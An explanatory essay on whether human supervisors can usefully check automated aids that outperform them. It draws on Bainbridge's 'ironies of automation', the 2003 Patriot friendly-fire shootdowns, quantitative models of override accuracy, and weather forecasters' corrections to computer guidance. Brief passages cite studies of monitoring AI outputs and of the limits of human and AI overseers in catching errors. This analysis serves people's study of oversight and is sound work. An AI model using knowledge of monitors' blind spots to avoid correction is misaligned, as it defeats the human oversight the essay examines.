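# Keeping human supervisors competent when AI aids outperform them

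## Why supervisors are asked to check machines that do the job better

Human oversight of automation means putting a trained person in charge of a machine that makes decisions, so that someone can step in when the machine gets one wrong. Pilots oversee autopilots, weather forecasters oversee computer models, doctors oversee software that reads scans, and air defense crews oversee missile systems that can fire without them. The *supervisor* monitors an automated system's decisions and may stop or change them. (A supervisor who works the system hands-on is better called an "operator.") The automated system is the *aid*, which recommends a decision, or makes the decision unless the supervisor intervenes. An *override* is the supervisor's decision to replace or stop what the aid proposes.

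All of this presupposes that the supervisor can tell when the aid is wrong. Few people would doubt that with a crude aid, but it is much less obvious when the aid does the job better than the supervisor would. Institutions still appoint supervisors for such aids, usually assuming that good training will make them fit for the work. A British psychologist set out the doubt in 1983, before modern AI, and a missile system that the US Army fielded the following year shows what happens when an institution relies on training to answer it.

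### Approving and stopping

Engineers call the supervisor's work *supervisory control*. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which a person gives instructions to a computer and receives information from it, while the computer directly runs the process through its own sensors and effectors.

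Sheridan also drew up a scale of ten levels of automation, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces for air defense officers. At level one the computer offers no help, and at level ten it acts alone and ignores the operator. The most important difference here is between levels five and six. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At level six it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The two levels can look alike in a policy document because both give a person the last word, but if the supervisor is distracted, confused or late, the computer still acts at level six and does nothing at level five.

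Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, offers both arrangements. In semi-automatic mode, it will not fire until an operator authorizes the engagement, and in automatic mode, it will fire unless an operator halts it, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on and around Patriot for more than 35 years. The automatic mode exists because a ballistic missile arrives too fast, and the calculations for hitting it are too complex, for a person to take part in each step.

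Requiring a supervisor to approve each action does not guarantee that the supervisor judges it, and one who approves everything has as little effect on the outcome as one who never stops the machine. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note that in some of Patriot's accidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a misidentified aircraft. They attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, even against available evidence.

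### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. In it, Lisanne Bainbridge criticizes designers who think human operators are unreliable and try to engineer them out. She points out that these designers still leave operators every task the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators are mostly left to check that the automatic system works properly and to take over when it doesn't, and Bainbridge examines what each job demands.

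Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced process operator can bring a plant's output to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, and fine timing goes first, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Researchers have since measured this loss of skill in several professions. If the output starts to swing, such an operator also has trouble telling whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator takes over, so the job requires more skill than ordinary running does.

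Supervision also requires diagnosis, which depends on knowledge that people retrieve well only if they use it often. Bainbridge added that people acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their monitors had learned as manual operators, and that the next generation could not be expected to have the same knowledge.

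A supervisor also needs to know the present state of the process. Manual operators, she observed, might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In that time they built up a set of predictions and half-made decisions, which is more useful than a list of readings but takes longer to assemble. A supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have this knowledge. Training can't supply it either, because it concerns what a particular plant is doing at that moment.

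Bainbridge drew on the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments to explain why watching is harder than it looks. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms to catch rare faults, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Managers sometimes try to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

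Even a supervisor who is alert, practised and up to date faces the last difficulty Bainbridge described, which she called the more serious one. Engineers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If engineers can fully specify a decision, the computer will make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so no person can verify it in real time. The supervisor can only judge at some higher level whether the result seems acceptable. But if the computer was installed because human judgement is not good enough for this decision, the supervisor has no sound basis for accepting one result and rejecting another.

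The paper later makes a separate, more hopeful claim. Operators of a plant with frequent alarms get constant practice at controlling it and thinking about it. If the automation rarely needs intervention, they get none, and the employer has to provide the practice through simulators or regular periods of manual control. The paper calls it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

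The claim about training presumes that a person in good practice could do the job, and that automation has only taken away the practice. The claim about the impossible task is different because it concerns a decision that the person could not make as well as the computer even in good practice. More practice helps there only if it gives the supervisor something the computer lacks. Bainbridge argued that an operator can still check decisions in detail, but only if the computer uses methods and criteria, and works at a rate, that the operator can follow. This may not be the most technically efficient way for the computer to decide, but otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace back through it to find the point of disagreement.

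Her five-page paper draws on other people's experiments and on plant experience, not new data, and its impossibility claim is conditional. A machine can be better than people overall and still be worse in some recognizable kind of case. If supervisors can learn to spot those cases, they have a job they can do. The argument for training depends on such cases existing, and Patriot is a good example to examine because it had them.

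### The two shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from an older system, Safeguard, which the United States built to defend against the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is crowded and many tracks are ambiguous. Hawley and other researchers argued early on that its engagement logic was too "brittle" for that setting, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or unclear situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was delighted with the result, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. It then reduced its crews' experience level and training. Hawley warned of the consequences in a 1992 working paper, but it had no effect.

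On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both of its crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's identification transponder, which answers coded challenges from friendly forces, had a fault that its crew did not know about. Patriot's software recognized anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, using criteria that its programmers had made very broad to cover the many types in use around the world. The descending Tornado met those criteria. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, got no answer to their challenge, and fired in self-defense.

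The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the ministry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at under ten seconds, but the ministry's figure is probably more reliable because it comes from the board that investigated this accident. The board found that if the crew had held off, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. It also found that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, which left the crew with a radio relay through a neighboring battery and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The American investigation concluded that the crew had acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

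Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays the findings of US Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which then made the same mistake, as did a second battery. Each report made the others "increasingly confident", and the center ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's version, commanders shaken by the loss of the Tornado had told units to keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the command center ordered the launchers to "ready",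 intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its interceptor hit the jet while searching for the nonexistent missile.

The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to shoot, but in neither did anyone check the track against a source outside Patriot. In Central Command's version, the operators treated agreement between batteries as confirmation, though the batteries were of the same kind and prone to the same kinds of error. In Hawley's version, the officer believed that people still made the decision, when the mode setting had already made it automatic.

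US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in that campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The 18 percent often cited in discussions of the accidents is the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft, not the system's rate of misidentification. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. The some 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error would produce a few disasters. Because almost everything in the sky is friendly, an aid can classify nearly every track correctly and still be wrong in a worrying share of the cases where it signals an attack. The Army needed its crews to disagree with the system in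 those few false alarms.

### What the Army had taught its crews

The ministry's board found that the Army had instead trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley writes that they were to trust it "without question". The board called the crew "fully trained", but their training had focused on recognizing generic threats, not on the weapons Iraq actually had or on spotting false alarms. The Army conceded in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

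The Army had also had warning of the specific fault, since a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. According to Hawley, the developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training and procedures never covered it. Crews therefore went to war believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Supervisors are unlikely to know when to doubt a system if nobody tells them about its known faults.

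The Army's board of inquiry criticized Patriot training for its "rote drills" when the job called for "the exercise of high-level judgment", and said the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley and colleagues explain that drills had seemed adequate because much Army work, such as setting up a launcher, follows a fixed sequence that soldiers can learn by repetition. In an air battle, the next step depends on cues that the crew has to notice and interpret, and a trainee can pass every separate task and still not understand the battle as a whole.

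They also compared preparation times. A US officer starting from nothing could qualify to control Patriot engagements in about eight months, and an enlisted assistant in about nine. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months, including time served in a unit, and an American air traffic controller needed 28 to 40. Research on expertise suggested that a complex job takes at least two years of full-time practice. The comparison shows that the Army had treated automation as a reason to ask less of its crews. It can't show that another year of schooling would have saved the Tornado, and the authors did not claim that the longer programs were the right length.

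Hawley remarked that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". American policy required "positive human control" over automated weapons, which Hawley and colleagues took to mean that a decision to shoot must rest on someone's conscious thinking about the problem. In practice, Hawley wrote, people declared the requirement met if there was a warm body at the console.

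### Training as the remedy

Hawley was the leading advocate of better training, but he did not think training was enough. In *Patriot Wars* he set out three requirements for using such a system prudently. First, users must accept that it is fallible and build trust through experience, learning when to believe it and when to check it more closely. Second, they need real expertise, which comes from long hands-on practice with difficult cases under good instructors. Third, developers must be able to go back and revise the division of work between person and machine. Military programs usually fix a system's specifications at the outset and test it with users near the end, when it is too late to change much.

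By Hawley's account, the Army's most important change was to stop assuming the system was always right. It added further checks to the chain of command for engagements, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught trainees to question how the system had classified a track. Engineers added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages. Operators therefore went back to approving engagements instead of only stopping them. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes this as a step back from full automation. His team also ran a demonstration of expertise-focused training with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. He reports positive results but gives no figures.

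Units could now buy extra training equipment, but the Army did not make the change Hawley cared about most, which was to rebuild its courses around deliberate practice. In deliberate practice, a trainee works through hard cases with an expert who corrects each attempt. Courses became only slightly longer, and routine rotation still moved people out of their posts before they became proficient. Before a 2006 test of new software written partly to fix the problems of 2003, crews completed their scheduled training but did not reach the intended level of performance. Hawley found that simulated friendly-fire incidents were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported for fiscal year 2010 that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' capabilities and training. In 2017 Hawley reported that the same errors still occurred whenever a test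 departed from its script.

The problem extends beyond Patriot and the Army. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that after a warship shot down one of the Navy's own jets, a Navy investigation found a long pattern of rushed training, along with failed equipment.

The Army never fully carried out the training that Hawley proposed, so Patriot's record is poor evidence that training fails. It also does not show that the training would have worked. After 35 years, Hawley himself wrote that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system, and that expecting them to supervise it reliably was in many respects unreasonable.

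Teaching crews to distrust the machine has its own dangers. Kahn and colleagues contrast Patriot with Aegis, a Navy air defense system with similar automatic functions, which the Navy operates with more people and a stronger preference for human decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser in a fight with Iranian vessels, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although the system correctly showed a civilian one climbing.

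### What the remedy assumes

Training looked like the right answer to the Patriot accidents because the software was fast and mostly accurate but brittle in ambiguous cases, where a skilled crew could in principle have done better. The crew that shot at the Tornado could have used information that the classification criteria left out. The ministry's board thought a fuller picture of the air traffic would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. The Tornado was also following the published speeds and heights for a return to its base. Waiting even a short time would have helped too.

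These are examples of *independent grounds*, meaning evidence or judgement about a case that the supervisor did not get from the aid and that can show the aid is wrong. The crew had few of them that night because they lacked communications and suitable training, but such grounds existed, and an army could work to supply them. People had also written Patriot's criteria, so its reasoning could be inspected. An instructor could explain that a steep descent and a silent transponder might lead the system to classify an object as a missile, and a trainee could learn to doubt a classification based on that combination.

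Many newer aids offer neither advantage. An aid is *opaque* when the supervisor cannot follow or check how it reaches its answer, as with a neural network that has learned from millions of examples to read scans or make forecasts. Such an aid may also be more accurate than its supervisor in ambiguous cases, where Patriot was weak. Bainbridge's condition then holds, and the weakness that made training a sensible remedy for Patriot crews may be gone. If a supervisor is less accurate than an opaque aid even in the hard cases, what independent grounds remain for overriding it, and can any training supply them?

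## When a less accurate supervisor should overrule a better aid

A supervisor's only independent grounds for an override may be their own reading of a track or a scan. If they reach one of two possible answers and then see that the aid has reached the other, whether they should override it depends on how accurate each of them is.

Take a yes-or-no question where yes and no are equally common. Let *a* be the share of cases the aid gets right and *h* the share the supervisor would get right alone, and assume that each is as accurate on the yes cases as on the no cases. Assume also that their errors are independent, so the supervisor is no more likely to slip on the cases where the aid slips than on any others. The two disagree when exactly one of them is right. The chance that only the aid is right is a(1 − h), and the chance that only the supervisor is right is (1 − a)h. Dividing the first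 by the second gives the odds that the aid is right when they disagree:

[a / (1 − a)] ÷ [h / (1 − h)]

If an aid is right 95 percent of the time and a supervisor is right 80 percent of the time, then in 1,000 cases both are right in 760 and both are wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 230. The aid is right in 190 of those and the supervisor in 40, so the odds in a disagreement favor the aid by 4.75 to 1. The table repeats the calculation for a better aid and for a supervisor whose skill has fallen.

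| Aid's accuracy | Supervisor's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Aid right | Supervisor right | Odds for the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 230 | 190 | 40 | 4.75 to 1 |
| 99% | 80% | 206 | 198 | 8 | 24.75 to 1 |
| 95% | 65% | 365 | 332.5 | 32.5 | 10.2 to 1 |
| 99% | 65% | 353 | 346.5 | 6.5 | 53.3 to 1 |

When the aid improves from 95 to 99 percent, the number of disagreements barely changes, but the supervisor is now right in 8 of them instead of 40. A supervisor who never learns the right answers would have trouble noticing this change. The AI also tends to be right in real disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compares ways of combining human and AI judgements, found that correct AI choices were far more common than incorrect ones.

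Unequal base rates can change whether the supervisor should defer to the aid. If only one track in a hundred is hostile, and the aid classifies a track as hostile while the supervisor thinks it friendly, the 4.75 must be multiplied by 1/99. The odds are then about 21 to 1 that the track is friendly, and the supervisor should hold fire. A well-tuned aid already allows for base rates, so this correction helps only when engineers tuned the aid for a different setting. Patriot was arguably such a case, because it used logic from a system built for nuclear war.

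### Finding the right disagreements

The *correctable share* is the share of cases in which the aid is wrong and the supervisor alone would be right, which is 4 percent in the first example. The *spoilable share* is the share in which the aid is right and the supervisor alone would be wrong, which is 19 percent in the same example. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call these "opportunity" and "risk", and put them at 12.7 and 15.5 percent for one AI model on a set of oversight tasks. Someone who always chose the right party in a disagreement would reach the aid's accuracy plus the correctable share, or 99 percent in the first example.

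The spoilable share always exceeds the correctable share by a − h, whatever the pattern of errors, because the cases that both get right count equally toward both accuracies. So when the two disagree, the less accurate one is, on average, less likely to be right. To improve on the aid's results by overruling it, the supervisor needs some way to tell the 40 correctable cases from the 190 spoilable ones.

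A supervisor's way of deciding when to overrule the aid need not be perfect. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that if the aid is more accurate than the supervisor, and any answer they agree on stands, the pair beats the aid if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. The number of overrides affects only the size of the gain.

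The supervisor's own confidence is one possible guide. In the model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a worker who wants to be accurate keeps their own answer only when their confidence in it exceeds the AI's accuracy. Suppose our 80 percent supervisor is 98 percent accurate on a fifth of cases, knows which ones they are, and is about 75 percent accurate on the rest. If they override only on the cases they are sure of, they will correct about 10 of the aid's errors per 1,000 cases and spoil about 4 correct answers, raising accuracy from 95 percent to 95.6. With a 99 percent aid, the same policy would correct about 2 errors and spoil about 4 correct answers, because the supervisor is now less accurate than the aid even on those cases.

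This rule has a weakness. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers parties whose confidence is calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 90 percent chance happen 90 percent of the time. It proves that any fixed rule for turning such probabilities into a decision will, in some setting, do worse than even the less accurate party, unless it almost always defers to the same one. A supervisor may be right in 98 percent of the cases they feel sure of but wrong in most of the few where a good aid disagrees, and their overall record would not reveal this.

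The theorem concerns the worst setting an opponent could construct, so it doesn't show that combining judgements usually fails. It does show that guaranteeing success requires either independent errors or a record of how both parties did on the same cases. The one exception is that a supervisor who steps in only when certain that the aid is obviously wrong can do no harm, provided they are right in those cases.

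Occasions when a forecaster can greatly improve on computer guidance can be rare. In *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, Brooks examined computer guidance for daily high and low temperatures in the United States in 1993. It was within 5°F of the truth 85 percent of the time and within 10°F more than 98 percent of the time. He thinks an error of less than 5°F is rarely worth correcting, and a forecaster could make a big difference on perhaps 14 of the 730 forecasts in a year. The forecaster first has to recognize those days, which tend to be the ones when the atmosphere is hardest to predict and the forecaster needs the most knowledge.

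### Shared errors and private information

These calculations assume independent errors, which favors the supervisor. People and aids often do worse on the same cases, because the image is blurred or the patient's symptoms are misleading. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) express the chance that both are wrong as the product of their two error rates plus a term that grows with the correlation between their errors. Shi and colleagues show that the correctable and spoilable shares each shrink by the same amount that this term adds to the joint errors.

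If the 95 percent aid and the 80 percent supervisor are both wrong in 30 cases per 1,000 instead of 10, a correlation of about 0.23, the supervisor can correct only 20 of the aid's errors instead of 40, and can spoil 170 correct answers instead of 190. When only one of them is right, the odds that it is the aid rise from 4.75:1 to 8.5:1. Someone who always chose the right answer when either gave it would be 97 percent accurate instead of 99. At a correlation of only about 0.46, the supervisor is wrong every time the aid is and can't correct any of its errors. The Patriot batteries that confirmed each other's mistake in 2003 were in a similar position.

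Independent errors are hard to produce deliberately. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation of errors and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting tasks. Prompting the models to err in different places from people had limited effect.

Private information, by contrast, enlarges the correctable share, because it makes the supervisor right in cases where the aid, lacking it, is likely to be wrong. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. If the supervisor and the aid were never wrong together, the correctable share in the first example would rise to 5 percent and a perfect chooser would never err. Private information also helps the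 supervisor recognize which cases to question. A crew that hears by radio of a friendly jet with a dead transponder knows to question that track without having to gauge its own confidence.

With an opaque aid, though, the supervisor may not know whether the aid already has the information. A doctor who overrides a risk score because the patient smokes gains nothing if the score already reflects smoking. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat their own view and the AI's as separate evidence when the two partly rest on the same facts. As the overlap grows, the assisted person outperforms both the AI alone and the unassisted person over a narrower range of AI ability. Above that range, the AI does better alone.

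### The same supervisor with a better aid

Now suppose the supervisor catches 60 percent of the aid's mistakes and wrongly challenges 5 percent of its correct answers. Every challenge replaces the aid's answer, and both rates stay fixed as the aid improves.

| Aid's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct answers spoiled | Share of overrides that are right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
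| 20% | 120 | 40 | 75% | +8 points |
| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 39% | −1.75 points |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | 11% | −4.35 points |

The supervisor who was a real asset to a mediocre aid makes a very good one worse, without having lost any skill. There are simply fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to challenge by mistake. (The pair's total accuracy still rises between the last two rows, from 93.25 to 94.65 percent, so an institution that tracks only the total might not see a problem.)

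Overruling an aid improves accuracy only if the supervisor catches more errors than they spoil correct answers. If the aid's error rate is *e* and the supervisor catches a share *c* of its errors, the share of correct answers they wrongly challenge must stay below c × e / (1 − e). For a supervisor who catches 60 percent of errors, that limit is 15 percent when the aid errs in 20 percent of cases, 3.2 percent when it errs in 5 percent, and 0.6 percent when it errs in 1 percent. A supervisor who catches 60 percent of errors and challenges 5 percent of correct answers therefore helps only if the aid errs in more than about 7.7 percent of cases. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that judges teaching videos, experts caught 44 percent of planted errors and challenged 10 percent of correct outputs. If they had replaced every answer they challenged, they would have improved only a system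 that erred in more than about 18.5 percent of cases. They seldom changed their own ratings, even when they had recognized an error.

A sensible supervisor might demand stronger evidence before stepping in as the aid improved, instead of challenging it at the same rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, and signal detection theory lets us calculate how much this stricter standard helps. In the theory's standard form, the evidence of an error varies along two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for wrong answers and one for right ones, and the supervisor chooses how much evidence is enough. The distance between the curves follows from the supervisor's original rates of catching 60 percent of errors and challenging 5 percent of correct answers. With the 95 percent aid, the supervisor does best by catching about 27 percent of the errors and challenging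 0.6 percent of the correct answers, which adds nearly 8 correct answers per 1,000 cases. With the 99 percent aid, the supervisor does best by catching only about 7 percent of the errors, which adds a net gain of roughly one correct answer per 3,000 cases.

A supervisor who adjusts perfectly does no harm but has almost nothing left to do. Assuming constant skill may also be too optimistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so very accurate output can become harder to check as its errors become rarer.

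### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting errors gives them all equal weight, and Brooks shows how this misleads by imagining two forecasters who correct a computer's temperature forecasts. The first moves the forecast one degree in the right direction whenever it is off. The second changes it only when it is off by more than 10°F, and then corrects it exactly. By a standard statistical measure of error, the first forecaster improves the forecasts by 17.4 percent and the second by only 11.1 percent, though nobody would notice the first one's changes and the second has removed all the worst errors.

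In air defense the two possible mistakes are a wrongful shot and a wrongful hold. Suppose that half of 1,000 tracks are hostile and the aid is right 95 percent of the time. Alone, it makes 25 wrongful shots and 25 wrongful holds. If a supervisor who is right 80 percent of the time has a veto, so that the system fires only when both judge the track hostile, wrongful shots fall to 5 and wrongful holds rise to 120. The veto prevents 20 wrongful shots but adds 95 wrongful holds, or 4.75 holds for each shot prevented. It is therefore worthwhile if a wrongful shot is more than 4.75 times as harmful as a wrongful hold.

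That figure equals the odds in the first example and changes with them. With a 99 percent aid, a wrongful shot has to be 24.75 times as bad as a missed missile to justify blocking the shot. A less accurate supervisor can therefore have a respectable reason to block a better aid while believing that the aid is probably right. But the same ratio would make it reckless for the supervisor to order a shot that the aid advised against. And where a missed missile would hit a crowded base, missing it may well be worse than a wrongful shot.

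*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers of other systems' work. Giving them a detailed record of how the work was done cut the share of flawed work they missed from 1.4 percent to zero, but raised the share of correct work they wrongly flagged from 39 to 60 percent. When flawed and correct work are equally common, providing the record is worthwhile only if missing a flaw does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

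If wrongful shots are much worse than wrongful holds, engineers can make the aid itself more reluctant to fire instead of giving a person a veto. Most classifiers act when a score passes a threshold, and engineers can raise that threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, raising it until the aid makes only 5 wrongful shots results in about 84 wrongful holds, compared with 120 when a human veto reduces wrongful shots to the same number. A higher threshold therefore works better than a plain veto, and the greater harm of wrongful shots is not by itself a reason to involve a person.

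But the threshold can't use what the supervisor has seen. Suppose the system fires on a lower score when the supervisor agrees and requires a higher one when the supervisor dissents. If the supervisor's errors are independent of the aid's, the system can then keep to 5 wrongful shots with only about 55 wrongful holds. The supervisor is useful for their separate evidence, which is better combined with the aid's score than used as a veto, which discards the score.

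The reply also holds only if the aid supplies a trustworthy score and engineers know in advance how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The Patriot crew in Kuwait could not reset the system's broad missile criteria for an evening when friendly jets were returning. When the harm depends on facts that only the supervisor has, such as an airliner's route nearby, the supervisor has to take it into account. The evidence on how well people do this is discouraging. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) cites radiologists who had been told that an AI's probabilities were well calibrated and who still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own.

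### How much the supervisor affects the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much of what a system does comes from the human in it. They use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Take the uncertainty about the system's final action, such as whether it will fire. Then ask how much of that uncertainty remains for someone who knows everything the automated part observed and concluded. The human's causal responsibility is the second quantity divided by the first:

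Responsibility = H(action | automation) / H(action)

The measure is 0 if the operator approves whatever the aid proposes, because knowing the aid's output then removes all uncertainty about the operator's action, and 1 if the action has no connection to the aid's output.

They apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who sees a separate property of each object and always has the final word. The operator's share of responsibility falls as the aid gets better at telling the two apart, and rises as the operator does. It drops below 20 percent when the aid's sensitivity (the distance between its two bell curves) is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero at three times. The 95 percent aid is almost exactly twice as sensitive as the 80 percent supervisor. These results assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good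 the aid is. The operator's share shrinks only because such a person would seldom overrule a much better aid.

If the operator and the aid's designers weigh the two kinds of mistake very differently, the operator has reason to rely less on even a far superior aid. With an aid three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share rose from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent when the operator and the aid used very different cutoffs.

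The measure captures influence rather than usefulness. In the running example, a supervisor who ignored the 95 percent accurate aid would score about 78 percent and lower accuracy to 80 percent. The supervisor who overrode the aid only when 98 percent sure would score about 10 percent and improve on the aid's accuracy. An institution that tried to maximize human responsibility in this sense would reward bad overrides.

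The model also leaves out time, so it gives the same score to an operator who must approve each shot and one who can only stop it. With a minute or less to decide, as in Kuwait, those arrangements can lead to opposite outcomes. Even so, Douer and Meyer's main concern still holds. An organization can hold an operator fully accountable for a decision made almost entirely by the machine, and the operator may face legal liability and self-blame for an outcome they had little power to change.

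## What people have added to aids that beat them

Weather services have the longest record of what people add to a good aid. Since the early 1970s, the US National Weather Service has used a statistical method called model output statistics (MOS) to turn the output of its computer models of the atmosphere into local forecasts of temperature or the chance of rain. Forecasters read these products, which they call "guidance", change what they think is wrong and issue the official forecast. The service keeps both versions, so it can check whether the changes helped.

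### Fifty years of correcting the computer

By the mid-1970s, some managers wanted forecasters to concentrate on the next few hours and use the automated guidance unchanged for everything later. Leonard Snellman, who ran scientific services for the Weather Service's western region, thought this would ruin the profession. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977), he described forecasters who came to work, accepted the guidance, put it into words and went home without using their knowledge of meteorology. He called the spread of this habit "meteorological cancer". Forecasters had reason to accept the guidance, because superiors usually criticized departures from it that proved wrong but seldom praised those that proved right. Snellman expected forecasts to become significantly worse if the habit spread.

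He had little evidence of an actual decline. Forecasts for Chicago had become slightly less accurate over six years, and he admitted he would need more information before blaming the forecasters. He had better evidence that forecasters could still beat the guidance when someone gave them a reason to try. In December 1975 his region began ranking its offices every week by how much their rain probabilities improved on those from MOS. The forecasters' lead over the guidance had been shrinking, but it grew that winter, reaching a new high for the later parts of the forecast. The evidence covers a single winter with no comparison group, and the guidance was weak. In the western states, MOS rain probabilities were only 25 percent better than quoting the long-run frequency of rain.

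The region also compared forecasts for 16 airports. Forecasters correctly predicted 28 percent of the occasions when the cloud base fell below 1,000 feet, and MOS predicted 11 percent. Yet the two did about equally well on the Weather Service's standard score. The score hid the corrections that matter most, as an average did in Brooks's example of imaginary forecasters.

The decline that Snellman predicted never came. About 30 years later, Stern of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology found in *The Future Role of Humans in the Weather Forecasting Process* that forecasts had kept getting more accurate, although forecasters were finding it harder to improve on the guidance. Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth (2015), in *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts*, found the same rise in accuracy at 79 American weather stations. Official two-day forecasts had become as good as one-day forecasts were 10 to 20 years earlier.

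This doesn't entirely refute Snellman, because a forecaster who merely copies improving guidance will also improve. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues found that a national forecasting office's yearly scores for heavy rain correlated strongly with those of the two main American models (0.91 and 0.88). Finding out what the forecasters contributed requires comparing their forecasts with the best guidance they could have issued unchanged.

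Novak and colleagues found that, in predicting an inch or more of rain over the next day, forecasters scored 20 to 40 percent better than single runs of the American models and 5 to 15 percent better than the stronger European one. But the forecasters had no clear advantage, even for extreme rain, over an automatic product that combined many model runs and corrected their recurring errors. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected average of European model runs was more accurate than the forecasters. Novak and colleagues ask whether human forecasts are still superior. Using data from 2012 to 2014, Huntemann and colleagues found that a statistical correction of the European model, which the Weather Service had not yet put into use, was more accurate than the official forecasts for overnight lows and the chance of rain, and nearly as accurate for daytime highs.

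The forecasters' large changes to the MOS temperature helped more than their small ones. The small changes were frequent and reduced the error by about 5 percent. Occasionally the forecasters changed the temperature by more than 8°F, usually in the right direction, and those changes reduced the error by around 15 percent. A less accurate supervisor can improve on an aid only by picking the right occasions to disagree, and the forecasters seem to have recognized some of those occasions.

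They did so against MOS, though, which was not the best guidance they had. They could also see the European model, so some of their boldest corrections may have come from noticing that a better model's forecast differed. That is a useful skill, but an algorithm can learn it too. The office's lead over the European model's rain forecasts nearly doubled in five years. Novak and colleagues credit this partly to the office having begun to encourage forecasters to start from the most skillful guidance and change it only when they were confident.

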